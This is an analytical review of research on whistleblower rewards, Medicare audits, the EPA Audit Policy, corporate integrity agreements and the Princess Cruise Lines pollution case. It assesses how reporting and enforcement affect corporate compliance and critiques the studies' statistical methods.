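To test whether financial rewards draw employees away from internal channels, researchers need the rewards to change for reasons unrelated to fraud. Dey and her co-authors used changes caused by federal appeals court rulings, which bind trial courts only in the same region. A ruling can therefore raise the expected reward in one part of the country while it stays the same in another.

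The study compared changes in courts affected by three rulings with changes in other courts, using 5,138 suits filed from 1994 to 2012. A 1994 ruling limited the Justice Department's influence over settlements in cases it had not joined, which gave whistleblowers in the western states more bargaining power. A 2002 ruling allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint, and a 2007 ruling allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss.

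The third ruling is a weaker test than the other two. The study describes it as a decision on appeal, but the decision it cites came from a trial court in Illinois, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Lawyers elsewhere in the region may still have learned of the case and become more optimistic because it produced a very large award.

Suits increased by about 7% in the affected courts. The average court received fewer than three a year, so the increase amounts to roughly one more suit every four or five years, and the estimate only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. The Justice Department's investigations became more than a third longer. The department joined a larger share of suits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. Both shares rose by about three percentage points, from averages of around 18%. The researchers interpret this as evidence that larger rewards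 brought better information and did not simply attract weak cases. The increases were larger for whistleblower suits than for suits the department filed on its own, which makes it less likely that prosecutors had just become more active in those regions.

Some of the apparent improvement in the quality of suits may come from how the data are arranged. The data have one entry for each of 94 courts in each of 19 years, and in at least a quarter of the entries nobody filed a suit. The settlement rate and the length of the investigation appear to count as zero in those entries. Suppose a court receives one suit every second year and half of all suits settle. Its average yearly settlement rate is 25%. If it begins to receive one suit every year, the average rises to 50%, even though the suits are no better than before.

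The share of suits in which the employee had first reported internally rose by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval -1.5 to 3.3 points). This is the closest thing to a direct test of the crowding-out objection under the False Claims Act, and it does not support the objection. However, the same arithmetic tends to push this share up when suits become more frequent, which could hide a small fall. Some employees who would once have told a manager and got the problem fixed may also now go straight to a lawyer. The study cannot detect this change, because problems fixed internally never appeared in the court records.

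### What happened to the informants

In an earlier study of 17 employees who had exposed corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82% had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Dey and her co-authors followed a larger group for longer.

Researchers found the professional networking profiles of 89 qui tam whistleblowers who had worked at listed companies. On average, they spent about 1.1 years out of work. The next job was at least as good as the old one in 52% of cases and worse in 10%, while 21% became self-employed. An average of eight years after the suit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had left. These figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers fare, because people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep their profiles up to date.

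The researchers also matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age in similar jobs at the same firm. Relative to these colleagues, whistleblowers ended up in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were also more likely to face court judgments and claims on their property, especially in the first year. The researchers detected no difference in divorce, bankruptcy or criminal records, and their data could not show depression or anxiety.

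Neighbourhood income is a crude measure of a person's pay, and it may barely change when someone loses a third of her salary but keeps her house. The matched colleagues may also have differed in temperament or known nothing about the fraud.

The study compares these losses with an expected reward of about $140,000 (an 18.5% chance of settlement times an average settlement of $3.8 million times a 20% share). That average is probably too low, because the $3.8 million already seems to include courts and years with no settlement. Settlements in the sample totaled $18.3 billion, and 20% of that, divided by 5,138 suits, is about $700,000 per suit.

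Neither average describes what a typical employee can expect, since more than 70% of the suits brought nothing. Employees who received an award waited four years for it on average. The comparison between rewards and losses also leaves out employees who report only inside the firm and lose their jobs. They get no share of any recovery, though they may have a claim for retaliation. If a firm punishes both kinds of reporting, the act offers much better compensation to employees who report outside than to those who try to help the firm correct itself.

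### Medicare spending after the suits

The incentives also affect which frauds come to court. In Leder-Luis's model, a whistleblower and her lawyer sue if

chance of winning × her share × expected recovery > cost of suing

The recovery depends on how much the firm has already taken. Suppose a new scheme has cost Medicare $200,000 so far. With triple damages, a 40% chance of winning and a 20% share for the employee, the expected reward is only $48,000, which would not cover the cost of most lawsuits. Yet stopping the scheme early might save millions. Rewards therefore attract lawyers to large, long-running frauds, and somebody inside the firm still has to stop the small new ones.

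To estimate how much fraud the suits prevented, Leder-Luis studied four groups of cases with settlements above $100 million each. For each group, he built a comparison from other kinds of Medicare spending, or from other hospitals, that had followed a similar path before the suit. Fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, and few other payments rise in the same way at the same time, so he allowed the comparison to come from a different period. For example, if one kind of payment rose steeply until a suit in 2002, and another rose as steeply a few years later without a suit, the second suggests how the first might have continued if there had been no suit.

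| Alleged conduct | Settlements | Estimated net saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Admitting spine patients who could have gone home the same day | $214 million | $281 million |
| Other unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
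| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

The estimated saving is about ten times the settlements and far exceeds what the government spends on such cases, which Leder-Luis estimates at less than $108.5 million for healthcare suits in 2018. Each saving is net of higher spending on alternatives. In the spine cases, hospitals had charged $6,000 to $11,000 for a procedure with a short stay, when the same procedure cost $500 to $2,000 without one. Spending on the short stays fell by $539 million after the suit, but higher outpatient spending offset about half of that.

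The first group accounts for 92% of the saving. Medicare normally pays a fixed amount for each diagnosis, with extra payments for patients who cost far more than usual. Hospitals could raise these extra payments by manipulating their past charges. These extra payments had reached about $500 million a month when a whistleblower sued the hospital chain Tenet in November 2002, and they then fell by more than half.

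A change in the rules may account for much of that drop, because the formula that hospitals exploited applied only before 2004. If the suits prompted the new rules, whistleblowers still deserve some credit for the saving, but it would not show that hospitals had begun to police themselves. Another reason for caution is that the estimate starts from the date of the first suit, and a suit under seal cannot deter hospitals that do not know about it.

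The estimated saving depends heavily on what would have happened without the suits. In the main estimate, the extra payments would have kept rising at their earlier pace. If all the disputed spending had instead stayed at its level before the suits, the total saving would be $5.56 billion, still almost three times the settlements. Leaving out the first group, the saving was about $1.5 billion against settlements of just under $1 billion, which is a more plausible guide to an ordinary large case.

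The Botox case shows that a large penalty does not always prevent much future misconduct. Spending on the drug rose slightly after the suits. The manufacturer had illegally promoted Botox for headaches, and about two months after it settled, regulators approved the drug for migraines, a closely related use.

Leder-Luis chose successful suits with very large settlements, so the results do not extend to the many suits that fail. The estimates could also be too low in one respect, because he did not try to count fraud that other firms avoided for fear of a similar suit.

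Other studies of healthcare enforcement found similar effects. Howard and McCarthy (2021) studied the investigation of hospitals over implanted defibrillators, devices that correct dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock, and found that enforcement deterred overuse. Howard and Desai found that hospitals under investigation performed fewer angioplasties, a procedure to open blocked arteries. This response changed the treatment patients received, not just how hospitals billed.

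None of these studies examined what compliance departments did. Billing can fall because compliance staff start to act on employees' reports, but also because a manager tells doctors to stop using a certain code or lawyers decide that a procedure is no longer worth the risk. Companies that settle often also accept corporate integrity agreements, which impose compliance duties, so even a fall in the defendants' own billing may have several causes.

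### Audits and the software hospitals bought

A study of Medicare audits comes closer to showing what firms did internally. Medicare hires four private companies, each covering one part of the country, to look for mistaken payments, and pays them 9% to 12.5% of the amounts they correct. In 2011 Medicare let them check whether hospital stays had been necessary, because it suspected hospitals of admitting patients unnecessarily for short, profitable stays.

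An algorithm flags a suspicious claim, and a nurse or billing specialist then reads the patient's file. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found no error, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% found that it had paid too little. If the review goes against the hospital, it has to return the payment but owes no further penalty. The hospital can still lose money, because it has already paid to treat the patient.

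Auditors choose the claims most likely to contain errors, so hospitals with many audits differ from the rest. To account for this, Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared how admissions changed after 2011 at neighbouring hospitals on either side of a boundary between two audit companies. One company was more aggressive than the other, for reasons that had little to do with the hospitals along the boundary.

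Hospitals under the more aggressive auditor cut admissions more. Auditing one percentage point more of admissions (a 46% increase) reduced admissions by 2%, and the reduction persisted after Medicare scaled the audits back. Each dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved it $24 to $29. Payments the auditors reclaimed made up 11% of the savings, and the other 89% came from admissions that hospitals no longer made. Policymakers had counted only the reclaimed payments when they judged whether the programme was worth its cost, so they missed most of the savings.

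Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to adopt software that checks medical necessity. The software compares a patient's electronic record with the insurer's rules while staff are deciding whether to admit the patient. This is the most direct evidence in the three fields that outside monitoring led firms to buy compliance technology. Shi used an annual survey of the systems hospitals had installed, whereas researchers studying the SEC's programme had to infer better controls from better accounts or fewer admitted weaknesses.

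Hospitals' administrative costs rose by $178 to $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of the increase came in a single jump in 2011, which fits the purchase of new systems better than years of arguing with auditors. At those rates, hospitals spent another $4 to $6 for each dollar Medicare spent on monitoring. The programme still saved Medicare roughly $4 to $5 for each dollar that Medicare and the hospitals spent on it.

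Hospitals may buy software without using it, but a 2013 rule made it possible to test whether they used it. Under the rule, auditors could no longer question the necessity of a hospital visit that lasted past two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency department at 11 p.m. would pass the first midnight in an hour, while one who arrived at 1 a.m. would take 23 hours to pass it. Visits that began just after midnight were therefore more likely to be audited. Patients who arrived then tended to be older and sicker than those who arrived just before midnight, but this was also true before the rule, so Shi compared how each group's chance of admission changed once the rule took effect.

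In data from Florida, hospitals became less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, compared with those who arrived before. The drop was largest, at up to 25%, for patients with moderately severe conditions. It came mainly from hospitals that already had the software, so they seem to have used it to decide whom to admit. The patients they turned away were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This is reassuring about their health but not conclusive, because the data did not record deaths.

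Shi argues that many unnecessary admissions are honest mistakes, which hospitals have little reason to correct as long as Medicare pays for them. The audits gave hospitals a reason, and software could help because Medicare's rules were written down and the relevant facts were in the patient's record. Software would do much less to catch a doctor who invents a diagnosis, because the false diagnosis would also be in the record. A nurse who knew the patient might notice, but the study did not measure whether the audits made hospitals more willing to listen to nurses.

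## The EPA Audit Policy and self-policing by industrial plants

The EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from December 1995, encourages industrial plants to look for their own violations, whereas Medicare pays outside auditors to look for hospitals' mistakes. A plant that finds a violation, tells the EPA promptly and corrects it can escape most or all of the punishment.

A company's managers or lawyers decide whether to tell the EPA that it failed to file a form. A worker may have pointed out the problem, or a hired consultant may have found it, but the data that researchers have used do not record which. Studies of the policy can therefore show whether plants disclose violations and whether they comply better afterwards, but not whether their employees report problems.

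### What the policy offers

Companies had complained that inspecting themselves left them worse off. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes the case of the brewer Coors, which found through a costly audit that spilled beer at its Colorado operations was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the violations without the audit. A company could also reasonably decide against an audit because opponents can demand the resulting documents in court, and an employee who learns of the results may take them to the regulator.

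Several states responded with laws that kept audit documents out of court or gave immunity to companies that reported their own violations. The EPA opposed these laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and offered a narrower concession, the Audit Policy. It waives the part of a penalty meant as punishment, called the "gravity" component, but not the part that takes back the money a plant saved by breaking the rules.

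*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) sets out the policy's conditions. The plant must find the violation through an audit or similar systematic checks, not through monitoring that the law requires. It must tell the EPA within 21 days and before the agency announces an inspection or anyone gives notice of a lawsuit. It normally has 60 days to correct the violation, and it must also repair any harm, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. Repeat violations do not qualify, nor do those that caused serious harm or broke an earlier settlement. A plant that found its violation by chance still gets 75% off the punishment if it meets the other conditions.

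The EPA kept the other part of the penalty so that plants could not profit from violations they later reported. Otherwise, as Pfaff and colleagues point out, a plant that expected an inspection every December could switch off its pollution filter in January, claim in November to have just discovered that it was off, and keep the savings.

This rule also affects which violations are worth disclosing. Suppose a company cares only about the average cost. If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If it discloses, it pays only the savings. Disclosure is therefore cheaper when

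chance of detection > savings ÷ full penalty

A firm that discloses a violation under the Audit Policy can avoid the punishment but still has to pay back what it saved by not complying. Whether disclosure makes financial sense therefore depends on the savings' share of the total penalty, not on the total's size. The telephone company GTE saved $52,264 by failing to tell local officials about batteries filled with sulphuric acid, and the punishment would have been $2.38 million, so disclosure made sense if the chance of detection was above about 2%. A hypothetical plant that saved $800,000 by not buying a filter and faces a punishment of $200,000 should disclose only if the chance of detection is above 80%.

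In practice, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, the EPA had tried to recover the savings in fewer than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures. This may be because most of the amounts were trivial, but a company with a larger violation could take it as a sign that the EPA would let it keep the money.

### What makes plants disclose

By the same reasoning, plants should disclose more violations when inspections are more frequent or when an employee might call the EPA, because both raise the chance of detection.

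Very few plants disclose violations. Stafford examined about 631,000 sites subject to hazardous waste rules and found that 325, or 5 in 10,000, had disclosed an environmental violation of any kind in 2001. Regulators inspected only 3% of the sites that year but found violations at about a third of those, or roughly twenty sites for every one that disclosed.

Sites that inspectors had visited more often in the previous five years were more likely to disclose violations. A one-standard-deviation increase in a typical site's inspection history raised its chance of disclosing by about a fifth, though from a base of only 0.02%. State laws that gave companies immunity from penalties roughly doubled the chance. Laws that only kept audit documents confidential had no detectable effect, perhaps because they gave companies no direct reason to disclose.

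A 2008 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel similarly found that plants were more likely to disclose violations after inspections, enforcement actions and other scrutiny aimed at them. It also found that immunity had some effect.

Stretesky, in *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. He compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in fiscal 1999 and 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies whose violations the EPA had discovered itself. Enforcement initially seemed to matter a great deal, because in the two years beforehand the disclosers had averaged 0.89 inspections per plant, compared with 0.37 at the others, and more than twice as many enforcement actions.

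The difference disappeared once Stretesky controlled for company size, the type of violation, the region and other characteristics. Each additional inspection per plant multiplied the odds of disclosure by 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.16), which is consistent with no effect. Enforcement actions had no detectable effect either. The strongest predictors of disclosure were the size of the company and whether it had broken the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA), which requires plants to report hazardous chemicals on their premises to officials. Stretesky concluded that more inspections would do little for self-policing and that the money might be better spent elsewhere.

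His comparison cannot support that advice, because inspections also help the EPA catch violators. Suppose that among 1,000 lightly inspected companies, 10 disclose violations and the EPA catches 10 others. Among 1,000 heavily inspected companies, 20 disclose and the EPA catches 20 others. Heavy inspection has doubled the number of disclosures. But a researcher who looks only at disclosers and caught violators will find equal numbers of each in both groups and conclude that inspection made no difference to disclosure.

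He also averaged inspections over all of a company's plants. If inspectors made one additional visit to a company with 50 plants, its average would rise by only 0.02, even if the visit alarmed that plant's managers. Stafford and the 2008 study looked at individual plants, where such a response is easier to see.

The plant studies have a different weakness. A plant with no violations has nothing to disclose, and inspectors tend to visit large, complicated plants that are likely to have some. Stafford controls for plant size and type but does not observe undetected violations. Part of the link between inspection and disclosure may therefore reflect how many violations these plants had to disclose. Even so, these studies come closer to showing whether enforcement produces more disclosures, and their results indicate that it probably does.

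The EPA also sent letters to companies in some industries to draw attention to the policy, and companies in those industries had 3.4 times the odds of disclosing in Stretesky's main model. When he compared companies only within the same industry, the figure fell to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant. That comparison discards much of the relevant information, because the EPA chose recipients largely by industry. The letters seem to have had more effect on small companies, which are less likely to employ anyone who follows changes in EPA policy.

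### Mostly paperwork

A count of disclosures gives little idea of how serious they are. A 1998 EPA newsletter described 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of the violations were failures by GTE to notify officials about its batteries.

Pfaff and colleagues checked whether this case was typical by comparing disclosures from 1994 to 1999 with the violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those the EPA found. Violations of one section of EPCRA, on notifying local authorities, made up 58% of all disclosures. Discharging pollutants into water without permission was the most common violation in the EPA's own administrative cases, at 11%, but made up 0.03% of disclosures.

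The proposed penalties were also smaller before any discount, averaging $5,674 per disclosed violation compared with $17,800 in administrative cases. Average penalties were also lower for disclosed violations under most individual laws. Under the Clean Water Act, they averaged $1,320 for disclosed violations and $12,912 for administrative cases.

A missing form can still matter, because firefighters who do not know that a building contains acid may get hurt. But disclosing missing forms does not show that a company is looking for leaks, or that it would disclose a leak if it found one.

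The way penalties are calculated for disclosed violations explains much of this pattern. A company saves little by not filing a form, so nearly all of the penalty is punishment, which the policy waives. It may save a great deal by not treating its waste water, and it would still have to pay back those savings if it disclosed the violation. In five of the seven other cases for which Pfaff and colleagues had the figures, savings were 2% or less of the penalty.

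They also consider whether companies leave out emissions violations because the law already requires them to monitor and report emissions, which would make many of these violations ineligible under the policy. This probably explains some of the gap. But the EPA's own cases include plenty of emissions violations, so the required monitoring evidently misses or fails to prevent many of them.

Their most troubling suggestion is that some companies disclose minor violations as "red herrings", to keep the regulator busy and away from more serious ones. They offer this as speculation, and the mix of violations cannot confirm it. The strategy would make sense only if regulators pay less attention to plants that have disclosed violations.

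### Fewer inspections after a disclosure

Regulators appear to pay less attention to sites that disclose. In Stafford's estimates, a typical hazardous waste site had a 1.87% chance of an inspection in 2002 if it had disclosed nothing the year before, and a 0.04% chance if it had made a disclosure. Across all sites, disclosure cut the chance of an inspection by four-fifths on average.

| Record over the previous five years | Chance of inspection without a disclosure | Chance after a disclosure |
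|---|---|---|
| No violations found | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation found | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Sites that disclose violations differ from those that don't, so Stafford used state immunity laws to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of those differences. These laws give companies a reason to disclose but should not change which sites inspectors visit, because they do not cover violations found during an inspection. The argument is plausible, but with only 325 disclosers, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If each discloser had a 0.04% chance of inspection, the expected number of inspections among all 325 would be less than one.

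Stafford warns that a plant could disclose something minor and use the resulting "enforcement holiday" to commit more serious violations. Plants with bad records would be the most tempted, because they have the most inspections to avoid. The overall damage would be small because few plants disclose, but it would grow if the EPA succeeded in persuading many more plants to use the policy.

Inspectors could also have a good reason to stay away from plants that disclose violations. If those plants are policing themselves properly, inspectors can visit worse plants instead. Whether skipping these inspections is a mistake depends on how the plants behave after disclosing.

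### Whether disclosers improved

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated disclosure as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement resources away from disclosers. They also found that plants that disclosed and committed to self-policing later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This suggests that lighter treatment was justified for most disclosers.

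A plant can commit to self-policing without following through, and average results give little information about which plants keep the commitment. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied that question with data from 1993 to 2003 on plants subject to the Clean Air Act. They measured whether inspectors found any violations in later inspections.

They express the results as odds, the number of clean inspections divided by the number that found a violation. The odds rose 2.8-fold for disclosing plants that inspectors visited often. For disclosers in heavily inspected industries, the odds ratio was 13. This does not mean that clean inspections became 13 times as common. If 69.0% of inspections would otherwise be clean, the odds are

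69.0 ÷ 31.0 ≈ 2.23

Multiplying by 13 gives about 28.9 clean inspections for every one that finds a violation, and converting this back to a percentage gives

28.9 ÷ (28.9 + 1) ≈ 96.7%

The share of inspections that find a violation would fall from 31.0% to 3.3%. From the same starting point, the 2.8-fold increase would raise the share that find no violation to about 86%.

Plants with a history of violations were less likely to keep their promises, and those that disclosed improved more slowly than comparable plants. Yet in Stafford's estimates, disclosing sites with past violations got the largest reductions in inspections, leaving them about as unlikely to be inspected as disclosing sites with clean records. The two studies cover different laws and may not include the same plants. Still, they suggest that regulators should keep inspecting plants with bad records after they disclose violations.

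A clean inspection is also an imperfect measure of compliance. An inspector who trusts a plant because it disclosed violations may look less carefully and find fewer new ones. Environmental performance also improved in the 2011 study, so lenient inspections are unlikely to explain the whole result. Selection is harder to rule out, since a company that has just hired a good environmental manager may both disclose its old violations and commit fewer new ones.

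Research on audits themselves is less encouraging. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describe two 2011 studies with conflicting results. Their own found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste generators in Michigan. The other, by Khanna and Widyawati, found that plants complied better with the Clean Air Act in the same period if their parent companies, all large listed firms, had an audit programme.

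The studies covered different laws, periods and kinds of company, and they measured auditing differently. Khanna and Widyawati looked at whether the parent company had an auditing programme, while the Michigan study used plants' notices to the state that they planned an audit. Evans and colleagues found that, among 730 Michigan plants with sister plants in the state, counting a plant as audited whenever its company had audited any of its plants would misclassify 71. That is a large error when only about 4% of the 2,811 plants in their wider sample had announced an audit. In that wider sample, the estimated effect of auditing on compliance changed when they allowed for how companies organise such decisions.

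The null result from Michigan is consistent with the finding that plants that disclosed violations improved, because a plant can audit itself without telling anyone what it found, whereas one that discloses a violation has to correct it and explain how it will avoid another. But the result is a reason not to treat an audit as evidence of compliance. If a regulator rewarded plants just for conducting audits, they might conduct more of them without polluting the air any less.

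### Surveillance and threats

Short and Toffel distinguish two kinds of pressure. Under surveillance, inspectors often visit a plant or its competitors, whatever the plant has promised. Under an explicit threat, regulators tell a plant that it may face sanctions, and a plant that then promises to police itself may be trying to escape them. Short and Toffel conclude that surveillance makes self-policing more genuine and threats make it less so. They reason that self-policing depends partly on managers believing they ought to obey the law, and that a manager under threat may do only enough to make the threat go away.

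The evidence is fairly strong on surveillance but weak on threats. The odds of a clean inspection rose by a factor of 3.07 among disclosers that had faced no explicit threat and by a factor of 1.43 among those that had. If 69.0% of inspections were clean to begin with, these increases would bring the rate to about 87% and 76%. But the estimate for threatened disclosers is so uncertain that the difference may be due to chance.

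The threatened group had only 66 plants. On the logarithmic scale that the statistical model uses, its estimate is 0.357 with a standard error of 0.684. The estimate for the other plants is 1.122, with a standard error of 0.327. If the two are independent, the difference between them and its standard error are

1.122 − 0.357 = 0.765

√(0.684² + 0.327²) ≈ 0.758

The difference is about one standard error, and researchers usually want nearly two before they treat a difference as real. If threats had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the threatened plants runs from 0.37 to 5.5, so their odds of a clean inspection may have fallen by more than half or may have improved more than those of the unthreatened plants.

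The improvement is statistically significant among unthreatened plants but not among threatened ones. This shows only that the data were good enough to detect an improvement in one group, and it does not prove that threats did harm.

Even a clear difference could exist because plants that disclose violations only after a threat had worse intentions to begin with, so it would not prove that threats undermine good intentions. A regulator could still be right to threaten these plants if they would otherwise have disclosed nothing and improved even less.

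A plant that expects regular inspections has a reason to keep its promise to police itself after the EPA has granted the discount. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement. If they are right, a regulator that cuts inspections because plants have agreed to police themselves will weaken the self-policing it relies on.

### Whether leniency encourages violations

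Economists have long argued that lower penalties for violators that confess need not weaken deterrence. According to Stafford's summary, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed in 1994 that the reduced penalty should equal what a violator expects to pay if it stays silent. Suppose the full penalty is $40 million and the chance of detection is 25%, so the expected penalty is $10 million. A company that could gain $9 million from a violation will not commit it. If the government fines a company that confesses $10 million, the violation is still unprofitable, and the regulator no longer has to spend money investigating companies that come forward.

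Self-reporting also stops the harm sooner. In Robert Innes's later work, plants that disclose violations always clean up, while those that keep quiet clean up only if caught. Companies may also spend less on hiding violations when they can report them for a lower penalty. These benefits can justify a larger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's, although Innes shows that companies may then take less care to avoid violations.

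In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2026) object that the usual discounts can increase the harm to society when deterrence is already weak and misconduct pays. Suppose the government in the example cuts the penalty for a confession to $8 million. The company that could gain $9 million now does better to break the law and confess. Another company, which could gain $12 million, was already willing to break the law for an expected profit of $2 million, and it can now make $4 million by confessing.

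Admati and colleagues make the same objection to discounts for companies that set up compliance programmes. They also argue that executives' pay often undermines penalties on both companies and their managers. If executives earn more when misconduct raises profits, a cheaper settlement for the company gives them even less reason to stop.

The Audit Policy partly protects against this problem. It excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm, and it lets the EPA recover whatever the plant saved by not complying. Recovering the savings matters most, because a company that hands over its gains cannot profit from a violation, however small the punishment. The EPA tends not to collect this money. That does little damage while most disclosures concern paperwork, but it would do much more if companies began to disclose years of untreated waste water on the same terms.

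The objection is more serious for crimes that bring in large profits. The Justice Department's March 2026 leniency policy covers all corporate crimes except antitrust violations, as A&O Shearman notes, so it applies to bribery and fraud. Whether that policy makes misconduct more attractive depends on how much of the profit the government recovers and how likely it was to find the crime without a confession.

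The case for leniency is therefore stronger when violations are mostly accidental, as many missed filings are. A company cannot plan an accident, so a reduced penalty does little to encourage accidents, and the government learns about violations it would probably have missed. The case is weaker for deliberate violations, because a company can factor in the reduced penalty when deciding whether to break the law.

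### The policy since 2015

The policy remains in force. Roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. By 2015 the EPA was struggling to keep up with the disclosures, so it opened an online portal that handles many of them automatically. Companies must now use the portal to disclose any civil violation, unless they have recently bought the plant.

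Disclosures rose by 75% after the portal opened, to about 545 a year, according to Winston & Strawn. This is only about a quarter more than the 431 Stafford counted for 2001. More than half still involve EPCRA, the hazardous-chemicals law that dominated disclosures in the 1990s.

Automation makes it easier for plants to report violations, but also to abuse the policy. The EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls for screening disclosures, according to the National Law Review. The agency could not be sure that plants qualified for leniency, or that its staff would notice a disclosure that pointed to a crime or an imminent danger. Both gaps would help a company hide a serious problem among routine disclosures.

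The EPA has since moved further towards cooperation. On 5 December 2025 its acting head of enforcement told staff to put compliance ahead of prolonged negotiation and aggressive enforcement (Fish and Walkley 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects this to make the Audit Policy more important (*How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*). The cooperative approach could work well if inspectors keep visiting plants. If the agency also cuts inspections, the research suggests that fewer plants will disclose violations and that those that do will have less reason to keep their promises.

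## Compliance programmes imposed by settlement in healthcare and shipping

The EPA's Audit Policy lets each company decide how to look for its own violations, but after a fraud settlement or a criminal conviction, the government can write much of a company's compliance system and have outsiders check that the company runs it. In healthcare, the government does this through corporate integrity agreements, which often accompany a settlement. In shipping, courts can impose a compliance plan as a condition of probation. Princess Cruise Lines was under such a plan from 2017 to 2022, and its case is unusually well documented because the judge made the monitor's reports public.

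### Corporate integrity agreements

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) can exclude a healthcare provider from Medicare and other federal programmes. A hospital with many elderly patients could hardly survive exclusion. In a corporate integrity agreement, the provider accepts a list of compliance duties and HHS-OIG promises in return not to seek exclusion (HHS-OIG, *Corporate Integrity Agreements*). The provider typically does not admit liability for the alleged fraud.

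A comprehensive agreement typically lasts five years. HHS-OIG requires the provider to hire a compliance officer, write policies, train its staff and set up a confidential disclosure programme for employees to report problems. The provider must also pay an independent organisation to review its work every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the terms vary little because HHS-OIG negotiates from six templates. Providers send HHS-OIG periodic reports, and HHS-OIG assigns someone to monitor each agreement. Between 2005 and 2017, the most common allegations behind new agreements were billing for services never provided and billing for services patients did not need.

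Suppose a home-care company bills Medicare for visits that its nurses never made. Under the procedure in HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQ*, a review of claims starts with a sample of 50. If 5% of the company's claims are false, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If only 1% are false, the chance falls to about 39%. The reviewer also has to recognise the false claim, which is hard if someone has forged the record of the visit. A nurse who knows she was at home that day could expose the false claim at once through the disclosure programme, but the agreement cannot make her trust the programme.

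A provider that breaches its agreement owes fixed penalties, and a serious breach can lead to exclusion from the federal programmes. In one case that HHS-OIG describes, the outside reviewer's second and third annual reports identified overpayments to Grace and Theophilus Egbujor, who did not repay the money. A judge ordered them to pay $1,322,500 in penalties, and an appeals board upheld the order. They still did not comply, and HHS-OIG excluded them for five years from 20 January 2021. The office moved faster against La Fuente, an Oklahoma supplier of artificial eyes that also failed to repay money its reviewer had identified. According to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement*, La Fuente received a notice on 10 July 2018 and was excluded by 14 September.

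These cases give little evidence about whether the agreements work. They show that reviewers found incorrect payments well after the agreements began, and that HHS-OIG will carry out its threat to exclude small providers. Excluding a national hospital chain would be much harder, because its patients would suffer too. The cases also don't show how often providers under an agreement return to fraud. Even a count of repeat offenders would be hard to interpret, since a provider may look worse than others only because a reviewer checks its claims every year.

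A better test would compare providers that settled with an agreement to similar providers that settled without one. HHS-OIG does not seek an agreement in every case, so such providers exist. But if it asks for agreements mainly where it expects more trouble, a simple comparison would make the agreements look less effective than they are.

### An engineer's report from the Caribbean Princess

Oil and water collect at the bottom of a ship's engine room. A ship may pump this oily bilge water into the sea only after equipment has reduced the oil to 15 parts per million, and the crew must log every discharge. The crew can instead burn the waste or unload it in port, which costs money.

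On or about 26 August 2013, engineers on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess used a pipe that bypassed the ship's pollution prevention equipment to pump about 4,227 gallons of oily waste into the sea, 23 nautical miles off the English coast. This date comes from the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2016). The department's press releases also give 23 August for the use of the pipe. The chief engineer said unloading the waste in port would have been too expensive.

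A newly hired junior engineer objected. The federal judge who later supervised the company told the Sentencing Commission that the engineer's supervisors condoned the practice and pushed back when he reported it (Seitz, 2022). He took photographs, resigned when the ship reached Southampton and gave his evidence to the British maritime agency, which passed it to the US Coast Guard.

His superiors then tried to hide what had happened by having the pipe removed and telling the crew to lie. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution* describes a meeting at which the chief engineer pretended to look into the allegations. He held up a sign reading "LA is listening", because a device in the room was recording and the Los Angeles headquarters might hear it. When the Coast Guard boarded the ship in New York on 14 September,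 crew members denied everything.

Investigators established that the illegal discharges had begun in 2005 and found related practices on four other Princess ships. Princess agreed to a plea deal on 1 December 2016 and pleaded guilty on 20 December to seven felonies: one of conspiracy, four of keeping false records and two of obstruction. On 19 April 2017 the court sentenced it to a $40 million penalty and five years of probation.

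### Why these cases come from crews

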